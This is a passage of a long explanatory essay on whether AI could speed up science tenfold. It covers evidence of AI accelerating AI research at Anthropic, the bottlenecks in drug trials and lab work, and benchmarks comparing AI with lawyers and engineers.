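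The amount of code written is an incomplete measure of research progress, because writing code is only part of research. Thomas Kwa of METR uses a model to estimate, from the rise in code at Anthropic, how much faster its researchers have become, but others at METR disagree with the result. One reader of that analysis comments that, in product work, easier coding lets people test more ideas without finding good ones any more often. According to another comment, if researchers spend half their time on work other than coding, and code can't replace any of that work, even instant coding would at most double the amount of useful code.

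The companies' own figures mostly measure how much work they give to AI. Patel's *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) reports that the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who use coding agents most increased their use from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic said that Claude "led" over 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. These are large changes, but a company could double its spending on agents without doubling its progress.

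### What METR found inside Anthropic

The best evidence on progress itself is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and saw scores for its unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

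The public part of the evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. The main result in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) is that Anthropic's scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. A period of slow progress at Anthropic before late 2025 may also have made the later speedup look larger.

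Newer, unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change in pace and raise the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump when Mythos arrived and no lasting change. Including the internal models makes that reading much harder to defend.

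METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. But one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. If 80 per cent is right, AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR writes that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" because the company did not want to help competitors. The redactions included details of possible bottlenecks, which would be the most useful evidence for judging the feedback loop. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but readers have to take that on trust.

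### How much faster the researchers must be

If AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, it must have sped up the researchers' own work by much more than that. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. That progress comes from both larger training runs and better algorithms. Suppose each normally contributes a threefold gain a year, or ninefold together. At twice that pace, a year brings two years of gains, or 81-fold. If training runs still grow only threefold, algorithms have to supply the other 27-fold, which is three years of algorithmic progress in one.

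Researchers also need chips to test their algorithms. If thinking and experiments matter equally, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress with the same chips takes nine times the research labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up, Cotra estimates four to nine times the labour, then raises this to about ten times because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal Slack polls, estimating that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treats those polls as very loose evidence. Programmers in its 2025 trial overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5, and the same error would reduce the staff's figure from 12 to 8. But nobody knows whether the error stays the same size as AI improves. METR had criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic staff for its small sample and question framing, and concluded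 that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk (METR, 2026).

Cotra's reasoning can also be used to roughly test the weak-link model. With an elasticity of 0.5, that model implies that unlimited labour could at most double the pace of algorithmic progress. METR's central estimate of a 1.8-fold overall speed-up from AI implies that algorithms are improving about 2.6 times as fast, which exceeds that limit and is therefore evidence against a bottleneck that tight. At the low end, where progress is 1.3 times as fast and AI causes 80 per cent of the increase, algorithms improve only about 1.5 times as fast, which is well within the limit.

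### The companies' thresholds

AI companies have promised extra precautions if their models start to speed up AI research dramatically, so they have had to define what counts as dramatic. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold is met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI capabilities improve at double the previous rate and automation is plausibly responsible for much of the increase. The baseline for that doubling is the fastest sustained progress the company saw before AI contributed much to the research.

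OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) sets "high" and "critical" levels for AI self-improvement. AI reaches the high level when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The critical level is fully automated AI research, which OpenAI would recognise by either a superhuman research agent or several months in which a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. A doubling of progress could meet Anthropic's threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's critical level.

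It is unclear whether Anthropic has met its own threshold, because the estimated speedup is uncertain and close to it. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. In November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

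These measurements are likely to get harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. When models solve nearly every task in a benchmark, further improvement barely changes the score, so an index of old benchmarks could miss some of the acceleration it is meant to detect.

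### Patel and Erdil

Forecasters used to think a large acceleration was unlikely. The International AI Safety Report 2026 cites a 2025 study on whether, by 2029, AI would make six years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in two years. AI experts put the chance at about 20 per cent and experienced forecasters at about 8 per cent. Such a threefold speed-up is at the upper end of METR's range for Anthropic.

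Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. He changed his mind that autumn, and in November he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Critics have pointed out that AI proves theorems without asking deep questions or founding new fields. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, because companies mainly want to know which method trains a better model and don't need a theory of why it works. A system that tries thousands of combinations of known ideas would therefore be more valuable there than in mathematics. Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind modern language models. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented it two years earlier from ideas already available. Genewein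 and colleagues give Patel's view some support, since they attribute most past gains in efficiency to many small improvements that add up.

But AI research has open-ended parts too, such as choosing which large experiment should get a month on the company's chips. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers described "signs of life". Leading models also fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own staff on research tasks. Patel says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that he has long argued that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. His forecast depends on AI researchers finding a way to supply those abilities, or doing very well without them.

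Ege Erdil is more doubtful, and sees about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Daniel Kokotajlo, on the other side of the debate, put the chance above 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, whereas Patel expects expert-level AI in every field by 2030. Even so, 20 per cent within about two years is a high estimate for the sceptic in a debate.

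Repeating METR's assessment could help decide between Patel's and Erdil's forecasts. Cotra notes that even holding progress at twice the old rate requires AI to contribute more and more, because each improvement is harder to find than the last. If Anthropic's progress in late 2027 is four or five times the old rate and its training runs have not grown unusually fast, the feedback loop is getting stronger and Patel's dates look reasonable. If progress is still about twice the old rate while AI does most of the research, then harder problems or scarce chips are offsetting nearly all of the extra effort, as one would expect if Erdil's later date is right.

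### What the loop would do for other sciences

A century of science in a decade does not need a software feedback loop. MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative case excludes one and still produces more than 300 years of progress. Ordinary falls in computing costs also support this conclusion. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls fourfold a year, work that costs $1 billion today will cost just under $1,000 in ten years. At that price, thousands of laboratories could afford projects on the scale of the largest AI efforts of 2026.

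Using AI to speed up AI research would not be enough by itself to produce a century of scientific progress in a decade. It improves AI at whatever its developers can test, and a company that chose its training methods by their scores in mathematics and programming might end up with a system that had learned little about running a biology laboratory. Some of that knowledge can come only from practice in the laboratory, and only as fast as the laboratory work can be done.

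Turning discoveries into technology also takes investment. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, which Erdil co-wrote, attributes about 10 per cent of productivity growth to private research and development and 50 per cent to "capital deepening", or giving workers more equipment and buildings. Much of the research itself needs laboratories and instruments. Faster AI research could help by producing AI that designs better instruments or controls robots well. Until it does, the time experiments take will limit how much a laboratory can speed up, as Amdahl's law describes, whether AI software doubles in performance every year or every week.

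## How fast experiments, trials and checking can go

Developing a new drug involves most of the slow steps in science, including cell cultures, animal studies, trials in patients and a regulator's review. This usually takes 10 to 15 years, according to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, a review of laboratory and computer models of human organs. Drugs are therefore a hard case for the claim that AI could deliver a century of progress in a decade, and they are also the example its supporters mention most.

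### From an idea to a patient

Researchers first look for a target, usually a protein that contributes to a disease. Chemists design a molecule that acts on the target and then test it in cells and animals. If the results are good enough, trials in people begin. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) figures for each phase.

| Phase | People | Main question | Usual length | Drugs that move on |
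|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20–100 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | 300–3,000 | Does it beat the alternative? | 1–4 years | 25–30% |

Multiplied together, these rates mean that 6 or 7 per cent of drugs get through all three phases. The review of organ models gives a somewhat higher figure: about 10 per cent of drugs that enter phase 1 win approval. The phases also take longer in total than the table suggests, partly because companies need time between them to analyse results and raise money. For cancer drugs the three phases average 10.8 years, according to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*.

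Suppose discovering a drug takes four years, and trials and approval take another eight. If AI cuts discovery to a few weeks, the drug reaches patients after about eight years instead of twelve, which is only 1.5 times as fast. For a tenfold speed-up, everything from the first idea to approval would have to fit into about 14 months.

Rentosertib, a pill for a disease that scars the lungs, has followed roughly this path. AI proposed both the target and the molecule, which took about 18 months, according to the drug's maker. Human testing was under way by early 2022, and in September 2026 Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first patient in phase 3. AIAIAI.FYI lists the main results for October 2029, so approval before 2030 looks unlikely. By then rentosertib will have spent about eight years in trials and review. Even if AI had found the molecule overnight, patients would get it only about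 a year and a half sooner.

The drug closest to approval is zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis. Nimbus Therapeutics used physics simulations and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds, and identified zasocitinib in 2020. It may not count as an AI drug, since Nimbus's head of research rejects that label. In phase 3, about 70 per cent of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with about 12 per cent on a placebo. Doctors can see within months whether the drug works, but the FDA should decide on it in early 2027, about seven years after its discovery.

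AI could also help by choosing drugs that fail less often. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an analysis of 75 AI-discovered molecules that had entered trials since 2015. Nearly 90 per cent succeeded in phase 1, compared with 40 to 65 per cent historically, but only about 40 per cent succeeded in phase 2, which is no better than usual. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, and many of these molecules act on well-understood targets, where unexpected safety problems are rarer. The high phase 1 success rate may therefore be due more to the companies' choice of projects than to AI. There have also been prominent failures, such as Verge Genomics's drug for the nerve disease ALS, which did not get beyond an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*).

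If phase 1 success rose from 70 to 90 per cent and nothing else changed, about 13 per cent of drugs would win approval instead of 10. A similar improvement in phase 2, where most drugs fail, would matter more, but there is no good evidence of one yet. Rentosertib's phase 2 trial was encouraging but small, with 71 patients split into four groups. Over 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose gained 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on the placebo lost 20.

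### One project or many at once

If companies test ten times as many drugs at once, about ten times as many should eventually reach the market each year, even though none gets there sooner.

The delay matters a great deal over a single decade, though. Suppose trials and approval take eight years, and the number of drugs entering trials rises tenfold on the first day. Approvals continue at the old pace for eight years, because the drugs approved in that time entered trials before the increase, and then rise tenfold for the last two years. The decade yields 8 + (2 × 10) = 28 years' worth of new drugs at the old pace. If trials and approval took four years, it would yield 64 years' worth, and if they took one year, 91.

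Better drug candidates would raise these totals without making any trial faster. If the new drugs were also twice as likely to succeed, the eight-year case would yield 48 years' worth. But ten times as many trials would need about ten times as many patients, and for a rare disease there may not be enough in the world.

Running more experiments at once helps much less when each result determines what to try next. Suppose a chemist wants to find the lowest dose that works out of 4,096, and each test takes a month. Testing the middle of the remaining range each time halves it every month, so the search takes a year. With 15 tests at once, each round cuts the range to a sixteenth, and the search takes three months, a quarter of the time. Finishing in one month would take 4,095 simultaneous tests. In general, running *k* tests at once makes this search log₂(*k* + 1) times as fast.

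Unlike this chemist, other researchers often don't know in advance which tests could be useful, because they think of the next experiment only after seeing the result of the last one.

### What scientists report

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) draws on 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised AI models, and a survey of 637 scientists in the US and UK. The scientists said that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. For someone who works 45 hours a week, that is a gain of somewhat less than a fifth.

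About 41 per cent of respondents said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. About 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research in the past two years. In Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Codreanu says that 46 per cent of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its work.

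These answers describe what scientists think is happening. They are weaker evidence of how much faster science is going, because nobody measured what the same people would have done without AI. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. The survey also recruited through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Most of the study's authors work for Google, which sells AI to scientists.

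The growing backlog is especially hard to interpret. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study did not assess the quality of the hypotheses. Laboratories are missing discoveries for lack of capacity if the hypotheses are good, but if they are mediocre, AI has mostly made it easier to have ideas. About half of the scientists said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, so there is reason to suspect that some of the hypotheses in the backlog are fairly predictable.

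A commenter on Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* suggests that whenever a laboratory tests the hypotheses an AI system ranks highest, it should also test two or three from further down the list. If the lower-ranked hypotheses are right just as often, the ranking adds nothing, and a longer list of ideas is of little use to a laboratory that can test only a few.

Records of how scientists use AI also suggest that they use it less for physical work. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) classified about 207,000 research sessions. Gathering data takes 28.6 per cent of research time but makes up only about 12 per cent of sessions, according to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026).

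The same economists modelled how much AI could raise output on a fixed budget. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that widespread use of current AI would roughly double output in statistics and raise it 1.4-fold in chemistry. If AI did everything except physical work, output would rise 15- to 16-fold in some computational fields, but only three- to fourfold in laboratory sciences, where researchers spend about 40 per cent of their time on physical tasks. Amdahl's law alone would cap the laboratory figure at 2.5. The model's figure is probably higher because laboratories would save money on thinking and could spend it on more experiments. These are scenarios rather than forecasts, but they suggest that laboratory sciences won't get close to a tenfold increase unless machines also take over much of the physical work.

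### Laboratories that run themselves

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the result helps to determine the next one. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 mixtures for making proteins outside living cells. Ginkgo's robots tested them in six rounds of about 6,000 each, far more than people could reasonably test by hand. The cost of making the protein fell by 40 per cent. The approach worked because the reactions are small, cheap and quick.

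The start-up Capable says its laboratory can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data within 24 hours. Blekhman points out that only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs. Capable also built its own animal facility, obtained approval for its protocols in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Reorganising the laboratory accounted for most of the time saved. This supports Blekhman's view that AI alone doesn't remove the bottleneck, but also shows that a determined company can shorten steps that universities treat as fixed.

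The data at the end of those 24 hours come from cells and mice, so they can't replace a year of treatment in patients. Robots can also do only a narrow range of work. James Zou of Stanford told Hall that automated laboratories are mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, that animal work is much harder, and that the laboratories can be prohibitively expensive.

Better measuring techniques can matter as much as robots. *Scaling Science* (Ding, 2026) gives the example of a method that produced about 776,000 measurements of protein stability, all under the same conditions. Ding also wants laboratories to record their failures, which papers usually leave out. A model that learned from both failed and successful attempts to make new materials recommended conditions that worked 89 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for conditions that people chose. If AI systems had such records,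 they could avoid experiments that someone has already tried.

A 2024 paper's claim that scientists at a large company discovered 44 per cent more materials with an AI tool deserves no weight. Piper (2026), in *Why hasn't AI cured cancer?*, describes the paper as a notorious fraud, and MIT, where its author was a student, has said it has no confidence in the data.

### What could shorten a trial

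Much of the delay in rentosertib's phase 3 trial is not biological. Each patient takes the pill or a placebo for one year, but about 37 months will pass between the trial's first dose and its main results. Recruitment presumably takes up much of the other two years. The trial needs about 320 patients from 47 centres in China, or roughly seven per centre. If the centres could enrol all of them within three months, the trial might take less than half as long without shortening anyone's treatment. The first phase 3 dose also came 15 months after the phase 2 results were published.

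Reorganising trials can save some of this time. In a platform trial, several drugs share hospitals, rules and a placebo group, so a company doesn't have to set up each trial from scratch. *Financing drug development via adaptive platform trials* uses figures from a platform for ALS, in which each drug needs about 160 patients and 37 months. Separate phase 2 and phase 3 trials typically take 6.7 years. In the twelve-year example, saving those 3.6 years would cut trials and approval from 8 years to 4.4. If discovery also took only a few weeks, the whole process would be 2.7 times as fast. Part of the gain comes from combining phases 2 and 3, which companies can do without a platform.

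Surrogate measures, which change early and are used to predict the outcome patients care about, could save more time. Doctors can judge an HIV drug within months by the amount of virus in the blood, instead of waiting years to see who becomes ill. But a plausible surrogate can be badly wrong. In the 1980s doctors gave many heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting this to prevent sudden deaths. When researchers ran a large trial, more patients died on two of the drugs than on the placebo.

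"Ageing clocks", which estimate a person's biological age from proteins, are a new candidate for a surrogate. *AI-designed lung disease drug lowers biological age markers in early trial* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that researchers applied six of these clocks to data from the phase 2 trial of rentosertib, and the results suggested that the drug may reverse some of the ageing they measure. Breathing and safety remain the decisive tests for patients, however, as the doctor John Griffin argues in *The Arising — November 10, 2026*. To find out whether the clocks predict longer or healthier lives, researchers have to follow people until those outcomes are known. AI could speed this up by testing possible surrogates on stored blood from old trials whose outcomes are already known.

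Simulation is most useful for rejecting drugs early. Failures account for about 75 per cent of the cost of developing a drug, according to the review of organ models, so even a moderately good prediction of failure would save a lot of money and free patients for trials of better candidates. But Ding notes that when protein designers used AlphaFold 3 to screen their designs, a substantial proportion of those that passed this screen did not work in the laboratory. Correcting such a model takes more measurements, and Zitnik (2026) observes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that biomedical measurements are slow, expensive and only partly informative.

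The COVID-19 vaccines are the best evidence that trials can go much faster. Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine within three days of the virus's genome becoming public in January 2020, and regulators authorised it that December. Design took less than 1 per cent of that time, so even instant design by AI would have saved only three days. The other eleven months were still extremely quick compared with the ten years or so that a new vaccine often takes.

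Governments sped up Covid-19 vaccine development mainly by spending money earlier and accepting more financial risk, such as by paying for manufacturing before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Companies overlapped the trial phases, and regulators reviewed data as it arrived. Scientists had also spent years working on mRNA and related coronaviruses.

Some of the speed came from the pandemic itself. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled about 44,000 people and needed 170 cases of COVID-19 to show that their vaccine was 95 per cent effective. Those cases appeared within months because the virus was spreading fast. At a tenth of the infection rate, the same trial would have taken roughly ten times as long to record as many cases. A trial of a drug meant to slow Alzheimer's disease doesn't have this advantage, however much money a government spends.

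### Which delays are choices

Many of the delays in biomedical research come from institutional procedures rather than from work with cells or patients. Blekhman writes that a grant takes 12 to 18 months from application to award, if it succeeds at all. Ethics approvals and agreements to share data take many months, and peer review can add years.

People made these rules and could change them. Blekhman agrees, and thinks that funding a proposal within four weeks would help more than analysing its data ten times as fast. In 2020 a private programme called Fast Grants promised scientists working on COVID-19 a decision within 48 hours. A government agency that has to account for public money would probably be slower than an emergency programme with generous donors, but it need not take 18 months.

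The length of a trial is less clearly a choice, because some of that time is needed to check that the drug is safe. If 300 people take a drug and none of them has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be about 1 in 100. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 people. Faster recruitment can supply those people sooner, but a one-year trial of any size will miss a harm that takes five years to appear. Regulators could approve drugs earlier and monitor patients afterwards, which would get good drugs to people sooner but also expose more people to bad ones. AI doesn't remove that trade-off unless it can predict the harms.

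### When a field needs a new instrument

Particle physics has a different problem, because its experiments depend on a few enormous machines. Physicists proposed the Higgs boson in 1964 and found it in 2012, using the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN's member states had approved the collider in 1994, and it produced its first collisions in 2009. Its planned successor would cost about 15 billion Swiss francs and start operating in the late 2040s.

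Physicists can't easily build ten such colliders at once, the way a drug company can test ten molecules in ten groups of patients. Better theories can't make up for missing measurements either. AI can still get more out of the existing collider. The Large Hadron Collider's detectors can record only a few thousand of the 40 million events that occur in them each second, so better software for choosing which to keep might catch something that physicists now throw away. AI might also help engineers design smaller and cheaper accelerators. Unless such a design works or construction becomes several times faster, the next large collider will open too late to contribute to any decade that begins before the late 2030s.

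## What it takes to show that AI outperforms lawyers and engineers

A collider needs engineers to design it and lawyers to draft the agreements between the governments that pay for it. The thought experiment behind a century of progress in a decade assumes that AI does both jobs better than people. Showing that it does is harder than verifying a theorem, because no program can check whether one contract or bridge is better than another.

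The evidence needed also depends on what "outperform" means. Suppose a small company wants to license its patent to a large one. An AI system might beat the company's lawyer in an exam on patent law, or write a better licence when someone hands it all the facts. It might get the company a better deal for the same fee. Or it might look after all the company's patents for years, with no lawyer reading its work, and notice a deadline that nobody had mentioned. Good evidence for any one of these is only weak evidence for the next.

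### An exam passed before the job was done

In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which most American states use to license lawyers, and ranked it in roughly the top tenth of candidates. The researcher Eric Martínez later found that this ranking relied on the February sitting, when many candidates are retaking the exam after failing it. He estimated that, compared only with people who passed, GPT-4 was at the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on the essays, which are closer to a lawyer's written work than the multiple-choice questions.

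A few months later, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. They had used an older model than GPT-4, but the problem persisted. By late 2025, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had recorded several hundred court cases in which someone had relied on material invented by AI.

The bar exam is a fairly good test of people, because someone who has learned enough law to pass it has usually also learned to check that a case exists. GPT-4 had much of this legal knowledge but did not habitually make that check. The exam also supplies every relevant fact, whereas a client may leave out the most important one.

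### AI and lawyers on the same work

Later studies gave AI and lawyers the same tasks. In February 2025 the testing company Vals AI compared four legal AI products with lawyers on seven kinds of work, using material from law firms. The best product scored 94.8 per cent on questions about documents, compared with 70.1 for the lawyers. The lawyers were better at marking up changes to contracts and at research in company filings. That October, Vals AI tested AI products and lawyers on 200 questions in American legal research. The products scored 74 to 78 per cent, and the lawyers, who could use anything except generative AI, scored 69 per cent.

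These results are good evidence that AI can do better work on a set task, though vendors chose whether to take part, which probably favoured the AI side. The average scores also don't show how serious the mistakes were. A lawyer who overlooks a useful case and an AI system that invents one might lose the same number of marks, but a judge would treat them very differently.

*AI-Powered Lawyering*, by Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues (2025), reports a randomised trial in which 127 law students worked on six legal tasks using OpenAI's o1-preview, a product that looks up the law in a database, or no AI. On most of the tasks, AI raised productivity by 34 to 140 per cent. Students produced more invented material with o1-preview, but about as little with the database product as without AI. But when Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested products of this kind on their own, with deliberately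 difficult questions, the products gave false or unsupported answers 17 to 33 per cent of the time.

The trial shows that AI helped students, but it doesn't show that AI could replace practising lawyers. All of these studies also used systems from 2024 or 2025, so the error rates they report are probably higher than those of systems from late 2026. Newer tests do include legal work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes 206 tasks in eleven fields, including law, chip design and materials science. It ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first, but a ranking of models doesn't show whether the top model is better than a lawyer.

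### Software

Software is easier to test because you can check whether a program runs, but programmers reject plenty of code that runs, for example because nobody could maintain it. FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark from the company Cognition, therefore counts a change only if it is good enough to merge into a real open-source project. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that Fable 5.2 met this standard 49.1 per cent of the time, GPT-6 Astra 42.8 per cent and Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1 per cent. Fable 5.2 scored lower at its maximum computing setting than at the one below it. Its average cost per task was $44.70 at the maximum and $6.72 at the "high" setting.

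People who use the models are often more impressed than these scores suggest. Writers at Latent Space ran more than 20 billion tokens through GPT-6 Astra and called it one of a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". But Kan and colleagues call the newer GPT-6.2 Astra bad at software engineering. Both could be right, since an experienced user chooses jobs that suit the model and steps in when it goes wrong. METR's trials of programmers give reason to distrust impressions of speed. Its newest pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), compares people using a better model with people using an older one, so it also measures how much the models help people.

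Machine-checked proofs provide a different kind of evidence. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse), in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. A proof covers every input within its stated limits, whereas ordinary testing tries only a sample. For example, Claude proved that single-threaded test programs built from one library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

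Anthropic compares the work with verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, which took experts 20 person-years. At that rate, 123 libraries would take 2,460 person-years, but this greatly exaggerates the saving because the seL4 team proved that the kernel does exactly what its specification requires, a much stronger result than the absence of memory errors. The library proofs also don't cover cases beyond their limits, such as larger inputs, and someone still has to check that each one proves the right property, as with the Riemann proof.

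Even so, hardly anyone would have paid experts to verify 123 free libraries. This is probably the clearest case of AI outperforming engineers, and the AI did so by making affordable a kind of work that people seldom did.

### Physical engineering

There is much less evidence about physical engineering. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the model designed three working electronic devices from scratch before its release. A working device is better evidence than a plausible drawing. But three successes don't show that AI outperforms engineers unless we also know how many attempts failed, what they cost and what an electronics engineer would have made from the same brief.

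The Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, includes some design work. One client wanted a new version of an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5 did far better than earlier models, but the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* still calls its design unprofessional because of the crude prongs. Another client wanted a bathroom redesigned. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the room, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and its 3D model was malformed.

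A faulty bridge can kill people, unlike a faulty bathroom model, and the fault may not show until the bridge carries an unusual load. As with a drug's rare side effects, ruling out a dangerous error in 1 design out of 1,000 would take about 3,000 designs. Nobody could build 3,000 bridges as a test, but engineers already have other people recalculate important designs. A trial could give these checkers a mix of AI and human designs, without telling them which is which, and count the dangerous errors they find in each group.

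### Four general tests

GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, software developers and mechanical engineers. Experienced professionals write the tasks, and graders from the same occupation compare the AI's work with a person's without knowing which is which. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the person in about 48 per cent of comparisons.

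Scores have risen a good deal since then. Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with tasks written by experts, reports that five models from 2026 scored 79 to 86 per cent on GDPval's public tasks. On Mercor's private extension of the test, the same models scored only 58 to 65 per cent. Fable 5 came last of the five on the public tasks and first on the private ones. Developers may have trained the other models on work that resembles the public tasks, or Mercor's tasks may be harder in ways that suit Fable 5. The drop of 13 to 27 points is a reason not to treat the public score as a measure of professional skill.

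The Remote Labor Index has 240 projects that took freelancers an average of 29 hours each. Three people compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The best system met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects when the test appeared, and Fable 5 later reached 15.8 per cent. Anthropic then reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 and 20.8 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, according to Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026). With 240 projects, chance alone could move the higher figure by about six points either way, which is too little to explain the lead over GPT-6 Astra.

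For the index, the Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project. If it had spent the full $150 each time, each acceptable project would have cost about $950, compared with the $633 that freelancers charged on average. A success rate of 41.3 per cent on the same budget would reduce the cost to about $360. In both cases, the client would still have to pay someone to identify the acceptable projects.

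Epoch AI tests models on work its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Human graders checked the results against the requirements an employee would have to meet, and Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65 per cent. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported 82 per cent for Fable 5.2 and 65 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra. None of the six models tested that month met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre.

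*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests reliability rather than professional skill. It contains 544 easy questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, arranged in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly. Under the strictest rule, a model passed a group only if it answered all four variants correctly four times each. The same five models passed 86 per cent of the groups on average, and GPT-6.2 Astra did best with 92 per cent.

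If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes had been random, its single-try accuracy of 97.8 per cent would have given it only a 70 per cent chance of getting 16 answers in a row right. It did better because it got the same few questions wrong almost every time. A law firm could find mistakes like that by testing a system in advance, but it would have to check every piece of work to catch random ones.

The exam doesn't show that people are more reliable than models. Individual people answered 91 per cent of the original questions correctly, fewer than the best models did, even though Kelly and colleagues had removed questions that many people got wrong. Nobody tested whether the same person would answer 16 times without a mistake.

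| Test | What the score measures | Recent scores |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval, public tasks | Quality of work, as scored by Mercor | 79–86% |
| GDPval, private extension | The same | 58–65% |
| Remote Labor Index | Projects as good as a freelancer's | 41% for Fable 5.2 |
| Epoch AI's own work | Requirements met | 82% for Fable 5.2 |
| Humanity's First Exam, one try | Questions answered correctly | 96–98% for the five best |
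| Humanity's First Exam, 16 answers | Groups with no mistakes | 86% on average for the same five |

### Why the scores disagree

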